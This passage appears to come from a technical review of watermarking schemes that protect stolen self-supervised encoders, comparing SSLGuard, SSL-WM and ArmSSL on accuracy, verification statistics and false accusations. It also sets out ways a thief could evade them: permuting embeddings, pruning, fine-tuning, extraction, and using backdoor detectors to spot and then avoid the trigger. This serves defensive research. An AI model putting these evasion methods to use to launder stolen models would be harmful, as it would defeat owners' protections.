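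The main weakness of these experiments is that the tested thefts closely resemble the simulated one. The theft in the first row uses the same architecture, query images and matching loss as the shadow encoder. The other two each change only one of these, and only slightly, since a ResNet-101 is a deeper network of the same family and the "other" images come from the same collection.

Cong and colleagues say that they tested only the most effective attacks, which is reasonable if the thief's images will resemble STL-10. But their earlier experiments show that the best query images depend on what the thief wants. When they extracted the clean BYOL encoder with CIFAR-10 images, the copy reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.9% for a copy made with STL-10 images. A thief interested in that task would use CIFAR-10 images, and Cong and colleagues didn't test whether the watermark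 survives this. They also didn't test it against a contrastive extraction loss, like the one Dziedzic and colleagues used, or against a surrogate from a different family of networks. An owner could simulate several kinds of thief at once, but the experiments don't show how far the protection extends beyond the kinds simulated.

A thief could also evade detection more simply, by shuffling the 2,048 numbers in every embedding in the same way. The embeddings would remain just as useful to customers, who train their own classifiers on whatever order they receive. SSLGuard's decoder, however, expects the order used by the owner's encoder and would probably produce nonsense. An arbitrator with access to both encoders might be able to undo the shuffling by comparing their embeddings of ordinary images, but SSLGuard has no such step, and Cong and colleagues tested only disguises that add noise to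 the embeddings or round them.

### Accuracy, noise and pruning

The watermark has little effect on the accuracy customers get from the encoder. Cong and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks on each encoder before and after marking. In the published version of their paper, accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +1.6 percentage points. On STL-10, for instance, the marked BYOL encoder scored 94.0%, down from 94.8%.

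They then tried to damage the watermark in several ways. Adding random noise to the input images left the watermark rate at 1.00 for all three encoders, even when the noise was strong enough to cut accuracy on one task from 93.2% to 86.5%. (The paper lists this task as CIFAR-10, but it was probably STL-10, because the marked encoder scored only 85.7% on CIFAR-10 without noise.) Adding noise to the embeddings lowered the watermark rate, but not below 0.5, and reduced accuracy on STL-10 from 94.0% to 90.5%.

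Cutting off decimal places removed the watermark in only one case, the MoCo v2 encoder when the thief kept only whole numbers. The rate fell to 0.00, but accuracy on STL-10 also fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A thief who has the weights can also run SSLGuard again with a new key. This left the original watermark intact, but both keys then verify on the same encoder.

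Pruning, which sets the smallest weights in the network to zero, was more of a threat. It requires access to the weights, so it is relevant to a thief who took the encoder outright. The watermark rate mostly stayed at 1.00, but for the BYOL encoder it fell to 0.50 when Cong and colleagues pruned 40% of the weights. They take this worst case as evidence that 0.5 is a reasonable threshold. But their rule requires a rate above 0.5, so the thief would be cleared at exactly 0.50. The pruned encoder would still have been useful, since accuracy was 87.1% even when half the weights were removed by the more damaging method, which prunes each layer by the same proportion.

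Cong and colleagues suggest that owners could lower the threshold, since every clean encoder had a rate of zero. That would catch this thief and may well be safe. But with so few clean encoders, we can't tell how low the threshold could go before it caught innocent parties.

### A fine-tuning test that restores the watermark

Cong and colleagues also report that SSLGuard is robust to fine-tuning, but their experiment doesn't test what a thief would normally do. They trained the pruned encoders to reproduce the watermarked encoder's embeddings, using mean squared error as the loss and updating all the weights except those in some normalisation layers. They don't specify the images or the number of epochs. With 30% of the weights pruned, this training raised accuracy on STL-10 from 91.7% to 95.4%, and the watermark rate also rose.

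That result is unsurprising because the training target was the watermarked encoder. The procedure is another extraction that starts from a damaged copy instead of a new network, and it repairs both the encoder and the watermark.

A thief who adapts a stolen encoder to traffic signs or medical images would train it on those images, with their labels or with a contrastive loss. The watermarked encoder would no longer supply the targets, and nothing in the new training would preserve the response to the trigger. Training of this kind erased the evidence in the density test after 10 to 25 epochs. SSLGuard's watermark might last longer because it starts from a much stronger signal, but these experiments don't show whether it does. If the thief puts only the finished classifier online, Lv and colleagues found that SSLGuard can't verify ownership, because its decoder needs the embeddings.

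## Verification through a downstream classifier: SSL-WM

Suppose a thief steals an encoder, trains a traffic-sign classifier on top and puts only the classifier online. When the owner uploads a photograph, they get back only a label such as "stop sign", so they can't use SSLGuard's decoder, which needs the encoder's embeddings. The owner needs to give the encoder a secret behaviour that can be detected from the predicted labels, even though they have never seen the classifier and could not choose its labels.

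### A trigger that causes errors

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, proposed a trigger that makes any later classifier get the image wrong. The owner starts from a clean encoder *f* and fine-tunes a copy *f*′ on the original unlabelled training images *D* by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\,f'(x^t)\big) - \eta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big)\Big]$$

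Here *x*<sup>t</sup> is the image *x* with the trigger added, and η, set to 0.5, balances the two terms. The first term pushes the embedding of a triggered image away from the clean encoder's embedding of the plain image. The second keeps the embeddings of plain images where they were, so that honest customers notice no change.

To test a suspect classifier, the owner submits images with and without the trigger and counts how many labels change. Wu and colleagues tried this with a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a MoCo v2 encoder trained on ImageNet:

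| Encoder | Classifier's task | Labels changed, clean encoder | Labels changed, watermarked encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | STL-10 | 22% | 92% |
| SimCLR | Traffic signs | 37% | 93% |
| SimCLR | House numbers | 55% | 80% |
| MoCo v2 | STL-10 | 7% | 91% |
| MoCo v2 | Traffic signs | 12% | 94% |
| MoCo v2 | House numbers | 5% | 84% |

The watermark also survived when they fine-tuned every layer on the new task, with the trigger still changing between 82% and 87% of labels. But the third column shows that the trigger can also confuse an innocent classifier, because it is a 10 × 10 square that covers almost a tenth of a house-number image. A threshold between 55% and 80% would separate the two groups in this table, but Wu and colleagues don't propose a value, and an innocent classifier that is less confident in its predictions might well exceed it. They list reducing false positives as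 future work. Lv and colleagues add that an outsider can forge this watermark.

### One embedding for all triggered images

SSL-WM, the watermark by Lv and colleagues, trains the encoder to treat all triggered images alike. Write *e* for the encoder and *x* ⊕ *w* for an image with the trigger *w* on it. The owner minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}} = -\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sim}\big(e(x_i\oplus w),\,e(x_j\oplus w)\big)$$

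The utility loss is the encoder's normal training loss, such as SimCLR's. The watermark loss falls as the embeddings of different triggered images become more similar. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would minimize the watermark loss but be useless. The utility loss prevents this, so the encoder has to learn to ignore the rest of the image when the trigger is present. Neither loss determines where the shared embedding should lie.

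The images that carry the trigger during training form the shadow dataset. If they all came from the encoder's own training data, the encoder might learn to group triggered animals and vehicles but not triggered traffic signs. Lv and colleagues therefore collected 8,000 images from several sources (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, STL-10 and the German traffic-sign collection GTSRB). They rely on a finding from domain generalisation research that a feature which stays the same across several kinds of data tends to stay the same on other kinds too. For each experiment they left out the dataset that the thief's classifier would use, since a real owner wouldn't know which one it was.

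That precaution matters mostly for traffic signs, because CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CINIC-10 (another of the thief's tasks) all contain everyday animals and vehicles. CINIC-10 is also made up of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper doesn't compare against an encoder marked on images from a single source, so it's unclear how much the variety contributes.

### Why the classifier gives them one label

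Most downstream classifiers compute a score for each class from the embedding *h* and return the class with the highest score. In a linear classifier, the score of class *k* is *w*<sub>k</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>k</sub>. If we swap one embedding *h* for another, *h*′, the lead of class *a* over class *b* changes by

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot(h-h') \;\le\; \lVert w_a-w_b\rVert\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

When all the triggered embeddings lie close together, the classifier's scores differ little between any two of them. They therefore all get the same label, unless the top two classes have nearly equal scores.

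The similarities that Jiang and colleagues measured, 0.99 between triggered images and 0.85 between ordinary images of one class, apply to SSL-WM too. For embeddings of length 1, they correspond to distances of 0.14 and 0.55. A classifier that gives most pictures of dogs the same label should easily do the same for triggered images, whose embeddings are about four times closer together. When Jiang and colleagues re-ran SSL-WM, on every task more than 85% of triggered images got the same label. With a clean encoder, the most common label accounted for 10% to 15%.

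The label depends on the thief's classifier, and the owner doesn't need to know what it will be. A traffic-sign classifier might output "no entry", for example. The owner only has to notice that the classifier gives hundreds of different pictures the same label.

### From labels to an outlier index

The share of images in the most common label would be a natural thing to measure, but it depends on the number of classes. A share of 12% is ordinary with ten classes and suspicious with a thousand. Lv and colleagues instead measure how varied the labels are and compare this with the suspect's own behaviour on plain images:

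1. The tester gathers images from the thief's kind of task, 30 for each class, and repeats this to get *n* clean sets.
2. The tester adds the trigger to the images of one such set.
3. For each set, the tester records the predicted labels and computes their Shannon entropy, where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of images given label *i* and *M* is the number of classes:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\log_2 y_i$$

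4. The tester checks whether the entropy of the triggered set is unusually low compared with the others.

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally common (3.32 bits for ten classes) and zero when every image gets the same label. The paper prints the formula without its minus sign, presumably a misprint, since this would reverse the test. The test uses only the predicted labels, so it works even when the thief hides the confidence scores.

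The last step uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. This is a measure of spread that one extreme value can hardly affect. The tester takes the median of all *n* + 1 entropies, works out how far each entropy lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The outlier index is then

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mathrm{median}(H) - H_{\text{wm}}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

where *H*<sub>wm</sub> is the entropy of the triggered set. For data that follow a normal curve, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index counts standard deviations below the median. The owner claims the encoder if the index is above 3.

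As a made-up example, take a suspect classifier with ten classes and sets of 300 images. Six clean sets have entropies of 3.25, 3.27, 3.28, 3.29, 3.30 and 3.31. In the triggered set, 264 images get the label "ship" and each of the other nine labels gets four. The entropy is

$$H_{\text{wm}} = -0.88\log_2 0.88 - 9\times\tfrac{4}{300}\log_2\tfrac{4}{300} \approx 0.91$$

The median of the seven entropies is 3.28. Their distances from the median, sorted by size, are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 2.37, so the MAD is 0.02. The index is 2.37 / (1.4826 × 0.02), or about 80, so the owner claims the encoder. If the triggered set's entropy were 3.26 instead, the index would be 0.7.

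Suppose the classifier was not built on a stolen encoder, but the trigger looks a little like a ship's funnel. The classifier assigns 84 triggered images to "ship" and 24 to each of the other classes. The entropy is 3.14, close to that of the clean sets, but the index is 4.7 and the classifier fails the test. The index measures whether the trigger has an unusual effect, which need not come from a watermark.

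### Results on 22 classifiers

Lv and colleagues tested six encoders. Four were ResNet-18 networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and BiGAN, a method that learns by generating images. The other two were published encoders that they marked by fine-tuning: OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and BERT, which encodes text. For the image encoders, they kept the stolen encoder's weights fixed and trained only a classifier on top. The table gives the outlier index with the watermarked encoder, followed in brackets by the index with the clean one:

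| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CINIC-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 99.45 (−0.92) | 22.24 (−1.42) | 37.47 (−1.74) | 53.43 (0.02) |
| MoCo v2 | 27.97 (−0.83) | 99.45 (−3.92) | 27.26 (−0.67) | 53.97 (−0.31) |
| BYOL | 17.49 (−1.09) | 3.67 (−0.98) | 9.51 (−0.57) | 32.54 (−0.57) |
| CLIP | 4.22 (−1.50) | 57.07 (−3.59) | – | 5.94 (0.14) |
| BiGAN | 3.74 (−1.12) | 13.66 (0.38) | 6.02 (−1.62) | 27.09 (0.67) |

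With BERT, the watermarked indices on three language tasks were 16.18, 63.42 and 55.27. Across all 22 encoder-task combinations, the average was 33.50 and the lowest value was 3.67, so the test detected every stolen encoder. The highest index for a clean encoder was 1.22, from BERT.

The indices are mostly high in the traffic-sign column, which is the most encouraging because that task resembles neither the encoders' training images nor the rest of the shadow data. The weakest results are on familiar images, and three of them are so close to the threshold that the random draw of the clean sets might matter. Elsewhere, the paper gives an index of 9.73 instead of 3.74 for what looks like the same BiGAN classifier for CIFAR-10, with the same accuracy of 51.27%.

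Lv and colleagues also ran this test on encoders marked with SSLGuard, which has no procedure of its own for verification through a classifier. SSLGuard failed on CIFAR-10 (index −0.675), CINIC-10 (−0.674) and traffic signs (0.305), and narrowly passed on STL-10 (3.512). SSL-WM's indices on the same four tasks were between 47.06 and 88.95.

This is a little surprising, since SSLGuard's triggered images cluster just as tightly. The likely reason is that Cong and colleagues trained SSLGuard's trigger on one fixed set of private images, which does not prepare it to work on images from the thief's task. The trigger in this comparison also covered only 1.56% of the image, compared with 35% in most of SSLGuard's own experiments. The comparison shows that SSLGuard does not work behind a classifier in its current form, but an owner could perhaps adapt it.

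The watermark lowers accuracy by 0.41 percentage points on average, but the effect varies widely by encoder type. Watermarked BYOL encoders scored three to six points higher than clean ones, and Lv and colleagues can only guess why. Watermarked BiGAN encoders scored two to six points lower. Excluding BYOL, the average loss is 1.4 points.

The added training time also varies by encoder. Lv and colleagues report an overall increase of 22.81%, but that figure pools all the encoders, and most of the total comes from BiGAN, which took 6,700 minutes to train even without the watermark. SimCLR's training time rose from 603 to 1,072 minutes, and BYOL's doubled. An owner can also add the watermark to an encoder that is already trained. Marking the published CLIP encoder took 318 minutes.

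### Fine-tuning and pruning

SSL-WM has much better evidence on fine-tuning than SSLGuard, whose test trained the stolen encoder on the watermarked encoder's own embeddings. Lv and colleagues trained all layers of the stolen encoder together with the new classifier on the thief's task, which is what a thief would probably do anyway to get better accuracy. They don't give the loss or the number of epochs. The results were:

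| Encoder | Task | Accuracy, encoder fixed | Accuracy, all layers trained | Index, encoder fixed | Index, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 85.2% | 99.45 | 34.05 |
| SimCLR | STL-10 | 71.3% | 76.0% | 22.24 | 44.76 |
| SimCLR | CINIC-10 | 70.3% | 75.1% | 37.47 | 45.85 |
| SimCLR | Traffic signs | 64.3% | 98.0% | 53.43 | 480.54 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 86.0% | 4.22 | 31.86 |
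| CLIP | STL-10 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 57.07 | 21.51 |
| CLIP | Traffic signs | 26.5% | 93.1% | 5.94 | 100.71 |

The traffic-sign classifiers improved greatly, so the training must have changed the encoders a good deal, yet the watermark remained. One plausible reason is that the thief's images never contain the trigger, so nothing in the new training pushes the triggered images apart. The index can rise after fine-tuning even if the watermark hasn't become stronger, because a more accurate classifier gives nearly the same entropy for every clean set, which makes the MAD tiny and the index large.

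In a second experiment, the thief has a working classifier and fine-tunes it to remove the watermark. Lv and colleagues gave this thief 30% of the task's test images and trained with stochastic gradient descent until accuracy settled, in separate runs at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001. The index stayed well above 3 in both runs. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because 30% of CIFAR-10's test set is only 3,000 images and the learning rates are low, so the weights may not have moved far. Nobody seems to have tried the attack that worked against the density test, in which the thief continues training the encoder without labels on new images and only then builds a classifier.

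Pruning removed the watermark only when it also ruined the classifier. With fewer than 30% of the weights set to zero, SimCLR-based classifiers kept their accuracy and a high index. At 90%, the index fell below 3, but accuracy was only 12% to 22%. Adding random noise to the input images, at levels that lowered accuracy by no more than three points, left the indices between 22.97 and 167.50.

A thief could also look for the watermark before deciding how to remove it, and Jiang and colleagues report that newer detection tools find it.

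### The claim of 99.7% confidence

In their conference slides, Lv and colleagues state that if the index exceeds 3, "the probability that the model has been watermarked is at least 99.7%". That figure is the share of a normal distribution that lies within three standard deviations of the mean.

This conclusion is wrong even if the normal curve fits. The remaining 0.3% is split between the two sides of the curve, and only unusually low entropy leads to an accusation, so the false positive rate would be 0.13%. The probability that a flagged classifier is innocent is a different quantity and can be much higher. If an owner tested a thousand innocent classifiers and one stolen one, the test would flag the stolen one and, on average, 1.35 innocent ones.

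The clean encoders' scores suggest that the normal curve does not fit. Two of the 22 are more than three standard deviations from zero, MoCo v2 at −3.92 and CLIP at −3.59, both on STL-10. Under a normal curve, only about one in 600 sets of 22 independent scores would contain two or more that extreme. Both scores are negative, meaning the triggered images got more varied labels than usual, so neither led to a false accusation. But they show that an innocent classifier's index can be much further from zero than the 99.7% figure implies. If the scores scattered as widely in the positive direction, about one innocent classifier in eleven would be falsely accused.

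There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. Entropy has a maximum, and the clean sets lie close to it because they contain equally many images of every class. Their entropy can fall much further than it can rise, so the distribution should have its longer tail on the accusing side. Consider an idealised innocent classifier that gives each of ten classes the same number of images on average, with only random variation. The gap between its entropy and the maximum then follows, up to a constant factor, a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom. With plenty of clean sets, about 1.6% of innocent triggered sets would have an index above 3, twelve times the rate under the normal curve. None could score below about −2.1, so the two extreme scores don't fit this curve either.

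The most likely explanation for those scores is that the tests used few clean sets. A MAD computed from a few values can easily be much too small, which inflates the index in both directions. Lv and colleagues don't state how many sets they used. For traffic signs, one set takes 1,290 images (30 for each of 43 classes), so the 12,600 test images are enough for at most nine sets unless the sets overlap.

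A very steady classifier creates a similar problem. The fine-tuned traffic-sign classifier had an index of 480.54, so its MAD must have been very small. Entropy with 43 classes cannot exceed 5.43 bits, so an index of 3 on that classifier corresponds to a drop of at most 5.43 × 3/480.54, or 0.034 bits. An equally steady innocent classifier would be wrongly flagged as stolen if the trigger raised one sign's share of the labels from 2.3% to about 6.3%. Wu and colleagues' house-number results show that a small square can have a much larger effect than that on an encoder with no watermark, although their square was larger than the one in the SSLGuard comparison.

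### How often would it accuse an innocent party?

The direct evidence is better than these doubts might suggest. None of the 22 clean combinations came near the threshold for an accusation, and 16 had negative scores. But by the bound for clean records, even 22 independent trials without a false alarm allow a false positive rate of up to 13%, far above 0.3%. The 22 combinations involve only six encoders, so they aren't independent, and the bound for six trials is 39%.

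The re-run by Jiang and colleagues is less reassuring. Their watermarked classifiers scored between 17.56 and 31.43, which confirms that the watermark works. Their clean ones scored between 1.72 and 4.53. They call these scores median absolute deviations, but Lv and colleagues use the same term when they report the outlier index, so the scores are almost certainly outlier indices. If so, at least one classifier built on a clean encoder exceeded the threshold of 3 and would have been wrongly flagged as using a stolen one. Jiang and colleagues don't comment on this or say how many clean classifiers they tested.

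Raising the threshold to 10 would clear every clean classifier in both papers and still catch all seven classifiers that Lv and colleagues fine-tuned in full. But it would miss six of the 22 stolen encoders in the main experiment, and the threshold would still be a guess because the papers tested so few clean classifiers.

An owner could avoid relying on the normal curve by also testing the suspect with decoy triggers. The owner would need to have chosen the real trigger at random from a large family of patterns, and the tester would draw 332 more from the same family. If the classifier is independent, the real trigger is no different from the decoys, so the probability that it gives the lowest entropy of all 333 is 1 in 333, or 0.3%, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a ten-class task with 300 images per trigger, the test takes about 100,000 queries, which would cost $100 at the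 price Cong and colleagues assumed for an encoder service. It would also solve the problem of the steady classifier, since the decoys would disturb it about as much as the real trigger does. The owner would have to convince an arbitrator that the real trigger was chosen at random.

### Extraction is outside the threat model

All of this evidence concerns thieves who have the encoder's weights. Lv and colleagues leave extraction out of their threat model and defer it to future work. They argue that it's unknown whether extraction can effectively steal an encoder that sits behind a classifier. Even so, a thief could extract an encoder that the owner sells as a service, build a classifier on the copy and put only the classifier online.

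SSL-WM's watermark would probably not survive if a thief queried the encoder and trained a copy on its outputs, because the thief's queries wouldn't contain the trigger. SSL-WM also doesn't simulate this kind of theft while embedding the watermark, as SSLGuard does. Without that simulation, SSLGuard's watermark rate fell to zero on every copy.

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a separate scheme from the same group, addresses extraction. It makes watermark images from two ordinary classes, for instance by pasting part of a car into a picture of an aeroplane, and trains the encoder to embed the result like a bird. A thief who queries the encoder with ordinary cars, aeroplanes and birds then unknowingly collects the components of the watermark. The paper tested two extraction attacks on each of two SimCLR encoders. On average, 84% of the watermark images were still classified as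 the target class, far above the paper's 30% threshold. The paper also re-tested SSLGuard and found that its watermark survived extraction into a GoogLeNet, a different network family from the ResNets Cong and colleagues had tried.

But MEA-Defender's test counts how many watermark images the suspect model labels as birds, so the model needs a bird label. The one transfer to a new task that MEA-Defender reports, from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, keeps that label. If a thief extracts the encoder and builds a traffic-sign classifier on the copy, MEA-Defender's test has no target label to count, and SSL-WM's trigger probably didn't survive the extraction.

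## Watermarks that backdoor detectors can find, and ArmSSL's answer

The tight cluster of triggered images that makes SSL-WM work also makes the watermark easy for a thief who has the weights to spot. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and switches on with a trigger, typically produce the same pattern, and security researchers have built tools to find them. Two of these tools detected nearly all the earlier encoder watermarks that Jiang and colleagues tested. An honest customer who scanned a licensed encoder would get the same warning and couldn't easily tell the watermark from an attack. ArmSSL, Jiang and colleagues' own scheme, tries to keep the evidence without the cluster.

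### What the detectors pick up

In a clean encoder, the embeddings of triggered images overlap with those of ordinary images. Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings from encoders marked with SSLGuard and SSL-WM, and those of the triggered images formed a tight cluster outside the rest.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, a detector that looks for such a clump without needing labels or a downstream classifier. It measures the size of the smallest pattern that gives different images nearly the same embedding. This pattern has to cover much of the image in a clean encoder but can be small in a backdoored one. Adding a trigger to 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images raised the average cosine similarity of their embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one. DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern's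 size is below 10% of the maximum. On SSLGuard and SSL-WM encoders, it also recovered patterns that closely resembled the owners' real triggers.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) checks the finished classifier for backdoors. For each class, it computes the largest lead over all other classes that any input can produce. If one class can reach a much larger lead than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor. The method needs no real images and assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like. It can detect SSL-WM because the watermark sends most triggered images to a single class.

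Jiang and colleagues find the two older watermarks but don't remove either. But a thief who knows that an encoder is marked can steal a different one, and a thief who knows the trigger can refuse to answer queries that contain it.

### Why older detectors missed SSL-WM

Lv and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SSL-WM evades detection. They tried six tools, but neither DECREE nor MM-BD was among them.

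Three of the six detectors inspect the model. MNTD, a classifier trained to recognise models with backdoors, caught none of the watermarked encoders, perhaps because it was trained on supervised models. Neural Cleanse and ABS try to reconstruct a trigger for suspicious labels. Lv and colleagues count both as failures because the reconstructed patterns barely overlapped with the real trigger. However, Neural Cleanse found suspicious labels for three of the four encoders, and ABS for two. That might be enough for a thief who only wants to know whether an encoder is marked, although Lv and colleagues don't report how often the tools find suspicious labels for clean encoders.

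The other three tools inspect individual images. Beatrix caught at most 0.4% of the triggered images. Februus, which paints over suspicious regions, lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points but left every outlier index above the threshold of 3. The local outlier factor, which flags points in unusually sparse surroundings, caught about 1.4%. Lv and colleagues suspect it failed because each triggered image has many close neighbours. If so, the same tight clustering that lets DECREE detect the watermark keeps the local outlier factor from flagging the triggered images.

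Feng and colleagues had already shown why detectors that check one label at a time struggle with encoders. They planted a backdoor that made an encoder represent triggered images much like a photograph of the digit one. Neural Cleanse and ABS detected it in a house-number classifier built on that encoder, but not in classifiers for traffic signs or everyday objects, which had no class for the digit. This doesn't explain why MM-BD succeeds on SSL-WM, because MM-BD also compares classes. Lv and colleagues think Neural Cleanse fails because triggered images don't belong to any high-confidence label, but that ought to be a problem for MM-BD too.

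### How ArmSSL spreads the triggered images out

ArmSSL adds its watermark by fine-tuning a trained encoder. The owner groups the unlabelled training images by their embeddings and picks one cluster at random as the source class. The owner then takes *S* representative images from this cluster (200 for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, 500 for ImageNet) and adds the trigger to a copy of each. Images at the centres of other clusters serve as anchors.

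Write *e* for the original encoder, *e*<sub>\*</sub> for the watermarked one, and *x* ⊕ *w* for an image with the trigger. The evidence comes from a loss that makes the embeddings of each image and its twin orthogonal, so that their cosine similarity is close to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big|\mathrm{sim}\big(e_*(x_i),\,e_*(x_i\oplus w)\big)\big|$$

This loss alone wouldn't prevent a cluster, because all the twins could move to the same distant place. The owner therefore divides the twins among the anchors and pulls each one towards its own anchor *a*<sub>i</sub>:

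$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\Big(1-\mathrm{sim}\big(e_*(x_i\oplus w),\,a_i\big)\Big)$$

If the source class contains dogs, some triggered dogs end up among lorries and others among birds or ships. The two losses are mostly compatible, but they probably can't both reach zero. In Feng and colleagues' clean encoder, random images had an average similarity of 0.22, so a twin that lands on a typical anchor may not be fully orthogonal to its original.

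The third loss makes the triggered embeddings as a group resemble ordinary ones. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two clouds of points by projecting them onto many random lines. On each line *j*, the owner sorts the *n* projected values of the ordinary embeddings, *p*, and of the triggered ones, *q*, and compares them in order. In its usual form, with *J* lines, the distance is

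$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \Bigg(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(p^{(j)}_{k}-q^{(j)}_{k}\big)^2\Bigg)^{1/2}$$

Suppose three ordinary embeddings fall at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on a line. If the triggered ones clump at 0.9, they differ from the ordinary ones by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the distance is 0.56. If they instead fall at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the distance is only 0.13.

The last loss keeps the encoder useful by holding its embeddings of *N* normal training images close to the original encoder's:

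$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(e_*(x_i),\,e(x_i)\big)$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the four losses. It uses only the pair and reference losses for the first few epochs, then adds the two that hide the watermark. Marking took between 4% and 8% of the total training time.

### Testing pairs of images

If the thief offers the encoder as a service, the tester submits each pair and computes the absolute cosine similarity *M* of the two embeddings. A small trigger should barely change the embedding from an encoder without the watermark, so *M* should be close to 1. The tester makes an accusation if a t-test rejects the null hypothesis that 1 − *M* is on average no larger than a margin μ. Jiang and colleagues give no value for μ.

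If only a classifier is visible, the tester compares the classifier's confidence on each image and on its triggered twin. The null hypothesis is that confidence drops by no more than a margin τ on average, and the owner claims the encoder if a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. The margin was 0.15 for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette and 0.2 for ImageNet. The paper doesn't make clear which confidence it means. The natural choice is the score of the class predicted for the plain image, but the paper also mentions the total difference between the two lists of scores.

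ArmSSL's test images come from the owner's training data, so the tester doesn't need images from the thief's task. A traffic-sign classifier still outputs scores for a photograph of a dog, and the test checks only whether those scores change when the trigger appears. A thief who hides the scores therefore blocks ArmSSL's test, but not SSL-WM's.

The margin is a sensible addition, because almost any visible pattern changes a classifier's confidence slightly, and with enough images a t-test would detect even a tiny change. But the verdict then depends mainly on where the margin lies. Suppose the drop in confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs. With 200 pairs, an average drop of 0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.99, and an average drop of 0.20 gives about 0.01. Jiang and colleagues report p-values of nearly 1 for innocent classifiers, which means that the trigger's natural effect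 on them was clearly below the margin. They don't explain how they chose the margins, and if the trigger naturally lowered an innocent classifier's confidence by more than the margin, the test would wrongly flag it as stolen, however many pairs the tester used.

### Detection rates and false accusations

The experiments cover SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, with nine datasets for training and downstream tasks. In the main comparison, which leaves out DINOv2, every classifier built on a watermarked encoder had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, while classifiers built on clean encoders had p-values from 0.89 to 1.00. The DINOv2 encoder had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻³² when tested directly and 3 × 10⁻²⁵ when tested through a classifier. In a smaller test with four tasks, twenty pairs were enough to keep every p-value at or below 0.018. Jiang and colleagues recommend 200 pairs,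 which take about ten seconds.

Jiang and colleagues give the best evidence on false accusations of any watermark so far. They built 64 innocent SimCLR encoders, put classifiers on them, and accused none. By the bound for clean records, the false positive rate is then at most 4.6%, if the 64 trials are independent. Some of these encoders shared the owner's architecture, training images and settings and differed only in the randomness of training, a case on which SSLGuard was never tested.

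However, all the innocent encoders used SimCLR and the owner's architecture, and the large-scale results cover only two owners' training sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Whether a trigger disturbs innocent encoders depends partly on the trigger and the chosen images, so testing 64 encoders with a few keys is weaker evidence about the next owner's key than the bound suggests. The test on embeddings made no false accusations against 15 unmarked encoders, which is consistent with a false-accusation rate of up to 18%.

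The loss of accuracy is small. It averaged 0.25 to 0.61 percentage points for CIFAR-10 encoders, depending on the training method, and 1.13 points for ImageNet encoders. The Imagenette results varied more. One BYOL classifier lost 3.2 points, while a SimCLR classifier for house numbers gained 12.6, which the paper doesn't explain.

ArmSSL also stayed largely hidden from the two detectors:

| Watermark | Detector | Marked models flagged | Clean models flagged |
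|---|---|---|---|
| SSLGuard | DECREE | 64 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| SSL-WM | DECREE | 64 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| ArmSSL | DECREE | 8 of 64 | 2 of 64 |
| SSL-WM | MM-BD, four tasks | 64 of 64 on each | 0 of 64 on each |
| ArmSSL | MM-BD, four tasks | 0, 0, 1 and 4 of 64 | 0 of 64 on each |

Even with ArmSSL, DECREE flagged more marked encoders than clean ones, but the difference is small and could be due to chance. DECREE's failure is not very surprising, because Feng and colleagues designed it for triggers that give all images nearly the same embedding, which ArmSSL is designed to avoid. A detector designed to detect ArmSSL would be a harder test, but Jiang and colleagues didn't try one.

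### Fine-tuning, pruning and informed thieves

To test fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues trained all layers of SimCLR-based classifiers on the thief's task until they converged, which took 30 to 100 epochs. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and don't name the loss, though it was presumably the usual classification loss. These are some of the results:

| Encoder trained on | Thief's task and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value after |
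|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 77.7% | 77.0% | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 76.4% | 78.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 94.6% | 96.0% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| ImageNet | Traffic signs | 77.3% | 93.5% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 66.1% | 95.6% | 4.2 × 10⁻³³ |

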